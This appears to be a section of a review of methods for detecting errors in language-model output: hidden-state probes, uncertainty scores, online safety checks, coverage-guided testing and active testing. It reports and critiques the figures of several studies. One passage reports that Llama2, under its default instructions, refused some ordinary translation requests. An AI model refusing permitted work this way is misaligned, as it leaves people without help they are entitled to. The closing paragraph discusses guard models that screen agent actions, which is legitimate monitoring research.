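*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) ran 22 detectors on Llama-3.3-70B, and a few of them on eleven other open models. It argues that flawed benchmarks explain much of the field's apparent progress. Four of its six datasets, as researchers commonly use them, put both a correct and a false answer into the prompt. On HaluEval, a simple comparison of the two answers' wording reached an AUC of 0.98 without access to a language model. LUNA and PoLLMgraph avoid this flaw because they scored answers the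 models wrote. But neither study trained a text-only classifier on the same labels, which would have shown how well the wording alone predicts them.

Most of the 22 detectors did little better than chance once Hussain and Kantarcioglu allowed for cues in the wording. SAPLMA was among the exceptions, scoring 0.75 on TruthfulQA and 0.91 on HaluBench, a set of questions from several fields. Wording still helped on both, since the text comparison scored 0.69 and 0.77.

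Many grey-box methods use no labels, which puts them at a disadvantage against a trained probe. Hussain and Kantarcioglu also trained a classifier on token probabilities, which allows a fairer comparison. It scored 0.62 on TruthfulQA and 0.76 on HaluBench, well below SAPLMA, but added only about 2 milliseconds per prompt, compared with 111 for SAPLMA. SelfCheckGPT, which needs ten extra runs of the language model, scored only 0.56 and 0.54. Hidden states therefore seem to improve error detection when labels and internal access are available.

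That advantage disappeared on RAGTruth, which tests whether answers stay faithful to supplied documents. SAPLMA scored 0.46. Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57, but their results list one at 0.39 and another at 0.78. The higher-scoring method compares hidden states across ten sampled answers.

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, offer a reason why simple probes do well. They gave three models of about 7 billion parameters prepared true and false answers to read, and calculated the average hidden state for each kind. Subtracting one average from the other gives a single direction:

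δ = average hidden state of false answers − average hidden state of true answers

Measuring how far each answer lies along the direction δ alone gave an AUC of 0.834, and removing that direction reduced detection to chance. Logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, reached 0.952. SAPLMA reached 0.919, and none of twelve more complex designs beat logistic regression.

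The direction δ accounts for less than 3% of the variation in the hidden states, so LUNA's compression could in principle discard it. But when Lee and colleagues kept only 100 directions, their AUC fell only slightly, to 0.929, which fits LUNA's finding that compression did little harm.

Lee and colleagues' high scores, however, came from prepared answers that the model only read. In a small trial with Qwen2.5-7B, they applied the direction they had found in prepared answers to answers the model wrote itself. The AUC was 0.477, no better than guessing. The high scores therefore don't show that logistic regression would beat PoLLMgraph on a model's own answers, which PoLLMgraph was built to check.

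In fact, scores from different papers are hardly comparable at all. SAPLMA's results on TruthfulQA vary widely:

| Study | Language models | Labelled answers used for training | SAPLMA's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Four 13B models | 82 | 0.64–0.67 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Alpaca-13B | About 610 | 0.84 |
| Hussain and Kantarcioglu | Twelve models, 3.8B to 72B | About 1,300 | 0.63–0.87 |
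| Lee and colleagues | Three models of about 7B | About 3,300 | 0.91 on average |

The studies differ in their models, their training data, how they obtained the answers and how they built SAPLMA. PoLLMgraph's 0.83 to 0.88 would look excellent compared with the first row but ordinary compared with the last.

Some recent work still favours more elaborate detectors. Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection*, represent an answer as a network of tokens linked by attention, and report that their detector consistently beats other leading methods. Like LUNA, the detector uses relations between tokens, but it takes them from the language model's attention and isn't limited to neighbouring tokens. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, add a few trainable vectors to the input of Qwen3 models and improve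 on standard linear probes.

*DRIFT* (2026) reports that detectors using hidden states from the question alone beat earlier methods in most settings. This would let a system pass a risky question to another model before writing anything. The result also suggests that hidden-state detectors partly measure how likely a question is to lead to an error. A detector that uses only the question can't identify the false word in an answer, which LUNA's traces are supposed to do.

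Unfamiliar data remain the main difficulty, as they were for PoLLMgraph. Mrykhin and Malykh found transfer between very different datasets hard, and Lee and colleagues found that δ points in almost unrelated directions in different datasets. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) traces the leading result on RAGTruth to a spurious correlation. The detector generally did worse on the dataset's individual tasks than on all of them combined, which can happen when a detector identifies the task and some tasks produce more hallucinations than others. *Prompt-Guided Internal States for Hallucination Detection of Large Language Models* (2025) reports better transfer when a suitable prompt makes the difference between true and false text more consistent across subjects.

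## Uncertainty, monitoring and testing methods from the same group

In July 2023, three months before LUNA, Ma's group posted *Look Before You Leap* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2023), a study of error detectors that don't need hidden states. The researchers tested twelve ways of measuring how uncertain a language model is, and later extended the experiments to newer models such as GPT-4o. They chose methods that customers of closed models could also use, and they thought that inspecting the internals of models with billions of parameters, as LUNA does, would take too much manual work and computing.

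### Uncertainty scores

The cheapest scores use the token probabilities from a single answer. If p(v) is the probability of each possible next token v, the entropy of the choice is

H = −Σ p(v) × log₂ p(v)

Entropy is 0 when one token is certain, 1 when two tokens are equally likely and 2 when four are. A detector can use the average or maximum entropy over the whole answer. It can also ignore the alternatives and measure only how improbable the chosen tokens were. All these scores can be high even when the answer is correct, because the model may split its probability between two wordings of the same answer.

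Another approach is to ask the question again and see whether the answer changes. Huang and colleagues generated five more answers with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and calculated

disagreement = 1 − average similarity between the new answers and the original

If three new answers match the original exactly and two have a similarity of 0.5 to it, the average similarity is 0.8 and the disagreement is 0.2. A variant compares the new answers with one another. Huang and colleagues also tried replacing one token in the answer with one of the model's alternatives and letting the model continue from there.

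They tested these scores on eight general-purpose models and four datasets: two of questions, one of news articles to summarise, and one of French and English texts to translate. For each pairing of model and dataset, they calculated the correlation between uncertainty and quality. A perfect score would have a correlation of −1, with quality falling steadily as uncertainty rises. Disagreement between repeated answers had the strongest correlation in 21 of the 32 pairings, and single-answer scores had the strongest in only one. But 18 of those 21 correlations were weaker than −0.6. On Wiki-QA, a set of factual questions from Bing searches, disagreement with the original answer had correlations between −0.12 and −0.43. Correlations for average entropy ranged from −0.14 to +0.30, so with some models the more uncertain answers tended to be better.

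Quality here meant similarity in meaning to a reference answer, which is only a rough measure of correctness because an answer with the wrong year can be very similar to the correct one. Correctness is clearer for code, since a program either passes its tests or fails. With Code Llama on HumanEval, maximum entropy and disagreement both had an AUC of 0.75. On MBPP, disagreement had an AUC of 0.71 and maximum entropy 0.48, slightly worse than guessing.

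The code results for the newest models are too noisy to use. On HumanEval, the score based on the least probable token had an AUC of 0.91 for GPT-4o mini and 0.58 for GPT-4o. Huang and colleagues mention sampling 40 of the 164 problems, and the AUC figures for both models are consistent with a sample of 35 correct programs and 5 failures. With so few failures, moving one failed program in the ranking can change the AUC by up to 0.2.

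These scores miss some errors because the model makes them consistently. When Gemma2 was asked to summarise an article in which a triathlete described her training, it continued the story in the first person instead. It did much the same on every attempt, so its uncertainty was low. GPT-3.5's five summaries of a report of a fire in a park all included the two key facts, but each added different details, which raised the uncertainty even though the answer was good. Subtle mistakes were also harder to find than obvious ones. For the open code models, the best AUC was on average 0.095 lower for programs that ran but failed some tests than for programs that didn't run.

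The wording of the prompt can matter more than the choice of score. Llama2 came with standard instructions to be helpful, respectful and honest, which led it to open translations with polite thanks or refuse to translate. When Huang and colleagues removed the instructions, the best correlation for translation went from −0.19 to −0.75.

### Catching errors while the model writes

LUNA and the uncertainty scores above evaluate finished answers. Online safety analysis, the group's term for checking an answer while the model is still writing it, could stop a bad answer before anyone reads it and save the computation needed to finish it. Xie, Song and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark for such checks in *Online Safety Analysis for LLMs*. They use "unsafe" broadly, to include false answers, toxic text, poor translations and code that fails its tests.

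They first ran a pilot to find out how early an unsafe output becomes recognisable. They took 50 unsafe outputs from each of three datasets, cut them off after 25%, 50% and 75% of the text, and asked three people to judge the fragments. From the first quarter, the human judges recognised 88% of the false answers and 71% of the toxic texts, but only 8% of the faulty programs. Even with three quarters of the code, they recognised 15%. Automated judges recognised 64% of the false answers and 78% of the toxic texts from the first quarter.

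False answers are easy to catch early when they open with the false claim. For example, when asked how the Sun's position at birth affects personality, LLaMA began by writing that it has a major impact. Errors in code are harder to catch early because a program can go wrong on any line, and an unfinished program may still turn out to be correct.

The pilot included no safe outputs, so someone who called every fragment unsafe would have scored 100%. The pilot therefore can't show how often an early check would stop a good answer. One of the examples suggests that this could happen. CodeLlama had to write a function that checks whether a list is monotonic, meaning that it never rises or never falls. Xie and colleagues judged the first quarter of the code wrong because it returns "True" for any list of two numbers, but every such list is monotonic, so that part of the code is correct.

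The main benchmark compares eight methods:

| Method | Access | Reason for an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Random | None | Chance |
| SelfCheckGPT (adapted) | Black-box | A second model, Alpaca, judges the partial output unsafe |
| Average entropy | Grey-box | The average entropy so far is too high |
| Maximum entropy | Grey-box | The highest entropy so far is too high |
| Average likelihood | Grey-box | The chosen tokens are too improbable on average |
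| Maximum likelihood | Grey-box | The least probable chosen token is too improbable |
| Box | White-box | Too many tokens have internal values outside the range recorded for safe examples |
| Quantitative | White-box | A hidden state is too far from the nearest cluster of recorded ones |

Xie and colleagues ran the methods on five open models with about 7 billion parameters (LLaMA, Llama2, Alpaca, Vicuna and CodeLlama) and on GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The seven datasets cover question answering (three), code (two), toxicity (one) and translation (one). The benchmark leaves out LUNA, although Xie, Song and Ma had worked on it. The quantitative method is the most similar to LUNA of those tested, since it also clusters hidden states, but it doesn't use truth labels or transitions.

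### Counting the false alarms

Besides AUC and running time, the benchmark has three measures of what happens at a fixed cut-off:

- Safety gain is the share of all outputs that are unsafe and trigger an alarm.
- Residual hazard is the share of all outputs that are unsafe and trigger no alarm.
- Availability cost is a penalty for false alarms. Each false alarm costs 2 points and every other outcome earns 0.2.

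Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the share of outputs that are unsafe. If F is the share of all outputs that are false alarms, then

availability cost = 2F − 0.2 × (1 − F) = 2.2F − 0.2

These are some of the results for Vicuna on TruthfulQA:

| Method | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | AUC | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 0.26 | 0.08 | 1.03 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
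| Quantitative | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 1.16 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 1.43 |
| Average entropy | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.79 | 0.00002 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.00001 |

Xie and colleagues recommend the box method for question answering and translation when safety matters most, because it usually had the highest safety gain. But it achieved this by raising alarms about most answers. In the table, 34% of the answers are false, and the box method caught 76% of them (0.26 ÷ 0.34). Its availability cost of 1.03 gives F = 0.56, so it also flagged about 85% of the true answers (0.56 ÷ 0.66), a higher rate than for the false ones. (One sentence in the appendix suggests that only correct alarms receive the 0.2, which would make that rate 82%.) Maximum likelihood caught slightly more false answers with slightly fewer false alarms, and it needs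 no access to hidden states.

Maximum entropy, which they recommend for code, has the same weakness. It missed almost none of the faulty MBPP programs, but by the same arithmetic it also flagged about 95% of the correct ones, and its AUC on MBPP was 0.53.

### Did access to hidden states help?

The grey-box methods had AUCs at least as high as the white-box methods on most tasks. Average entropy was the best method on TruthfulQA, with a mean AUC of 0.76 across four models. On translation, the grey-box methods averaged 0.73 and the white-box methods 0.64. On HumanEval, maximum entropy scored 0.79, while the two white-box methods scored 0.62 and 0.64. The main exception was toxicity, where the quantitative method was best on LLaMA and Llama2, with AUCs of 0.75 and 0.77. The grey-box methods also ran at least a thousand times faster than the white-box methods.

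This is evidence against these two white-box methods, but not against using hidden states in general. Both methods were designed to detect unfamiliar inputs to other kinds of network. They learn only what normal internal values look like, so they can miss a false answer whose values look normal. By contrast, LUNA, PoLLMgraph and trained probes learn from examples of both true and false answers.

The 0.76 for average entropy is surprisingly high, because PoLLMgraph's experiments also used TruthfulQA and their baseline based on token probabilities scored only 0.52 to 0.54. The two results aren't directly comparable. PoLLMgraph used models with 13 billion parameters instead of about 7 billion, scored whole answers, and may have calculated uncertainty differently in its baseline. The difference still matters for judging LUNA and its successors, because a score of 0.76 would beat every competing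 method in PoLLMgraph's main comparison, as well as PoLLMgraph's own Markov chain. Only its HMM would score higher, and average entropy takes a tiny fraction of the computation.

There are reasons to doubt the higher figure. Random alarms should have an AUC of about 0.5, but on the 2,400 toxicity prompts they had 0.56 to 0.58 with all four models, so the benchmark's AUC figures may be somewhat inflated. For Vicuna on TruthfulQA, average entropy caught 26% of the false answers while flagging between 27% and 37% of the true ones, depending on how one reads the penalty formula. It's hard to see how a score with an AUC of 0.79 could do that badly at any cut-off.

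Xie and colleagues also tried combining methods, but found no combination that helped consistently. A majority vote of five methods had an AUC of 0.76 for Vicuna on TruthfulQA, lower than the AUC of average entropy alone. The best result there came from picking one of the five verdicts at random, with a safety gain of 0.26 and an AUC of 0.81. This is odd because a random pick should catch about as many false answers as the five methods do on average, and their average safety gain was 0.14. On MBPP, random picking had an AUC of 0.52.

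On the closed GPT models, Xie and colleagues could test only the six methods that don't use hidden states, with 100 examples per dataset. No method was best throughout. Entropy usually caught more unsafe outputs, while likelihood tended to have a better AUC and fewer false alarms.

### Choosing what to test

Hidden states can also help developers decide which inputs to test before releasing a model. *LeCov* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea of coverage that Ma's group had used in DeepStellar. It defines nine measures of how much of a language model's internal behaviour a set of tests has reached, such as the share of neurons that exceed a chosen level of activity at least once.

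Their tool searches for errors much as DeepStellar did, but it alters prompts instead of images, for example by swapping in a synonym or deleting a word. On Llama2-7B, an average of 76% of the tests guided by these measures produced a false or toxic answer, compared with 57% for three other methods. The gain was much smaller on Vicuna, where the averages were 49% and 43%.

*AcTracer* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2024) estimates how well a model does on a large test set when people can grade only a few of its answers. It clusters the questions by the model's hidden state, recorded from a middle layer just before the model starts to answer. It then takes more questions from the clusters where grades have varied most. Within each cluster, it picks questions so that the model's confidence on the sample resembles its confidence on the whole cluster.

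In the 2025 version, AcTracer had the lowest estimation error in 26 of 32 settings. But the main comparison includes only other elaborate methods and leaves out plain random sampling, the obvious thing for a developer to try first.

Later research on this problem, known as active testing, does make that comparison and does not use hidden states. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) use a second, often smaller model to predict which examples are most worth labelling. Their estimation error was typically 25% to 50% lower than with random sampling, and they could use a model with 7 billion parameters to choose tests for one with 70 billion. However, they tested the method only on classification tasks, where the model picks from a fixed list of labels.

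Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, found that a straightforward extension of that method to generated text did no better than random sampling. They instead have a cheaper model answer each question ten times and group the questions by how much the meaning of its answers varies. They then use a classical rule from survey statistics, which sets the number of labels for each group in proportion to

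size of the group × standard deviation of the grades within it

If a model gets half the questions in one group right, the standard deviation is 0.5. If it gets 95% right in another group of the same size, the standard deviation is 0.22, so the first group should receive more than twice as many labels. The true standard deviations are unknown before grading, so Liu and colleagues estimate them from the cheaper model's answers. Their method reduced the mean squared error by up to 28% compared with random sampling, and needed an average of 22.9% fewer labels to reach the same precision.

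Liu and colleagues object that AcTracer needs hidden states and that its estimate isn't guaranteed to be unbiased, that is, correct on average over many samples. Drawing questions at random within each group would guarantee this, but AcTracer's way of matching confidence doesn't. However, Liu and colleagues didn't run AcTracer, so it remains unclear whether hidden states would help choose better tests on models where they are available.

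### Robots and agents

The group has also worked on language models that plan a robot's actions, where a mistake can cause physical damage. In 2023, Zhou, Song, Ma and others developed ISR-LLM, a system in which a model revises its own plan. Xie and colleagues write that adding validators to check the plan improved results on long sequences of tasks. In the abstract of an October 2024 talk at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University (PolyU, 2024), Ma describes his team's work on AI-driven physical systems, emphasizing the move from simulation to the real world. His subject in November 2025 was AI agents, models that carry out tasks by using tools, according to SUSTech's *Trustworthiness Assurance of Intelligent Systems in the Age of AI Agents* (2025).

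With agents, a model's hidden states may reveal something that its output does not. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) examines guard models, which screen an agent's actions. Their output could not reliably distinguish safe from unsafe uses of a tool, but a direct reading of their internal layers ranked the two correctly up to 94% of the time. The experiment used carefully matched pairs, and ranking these is easier than spotting a single unsafe action in ordinary use.
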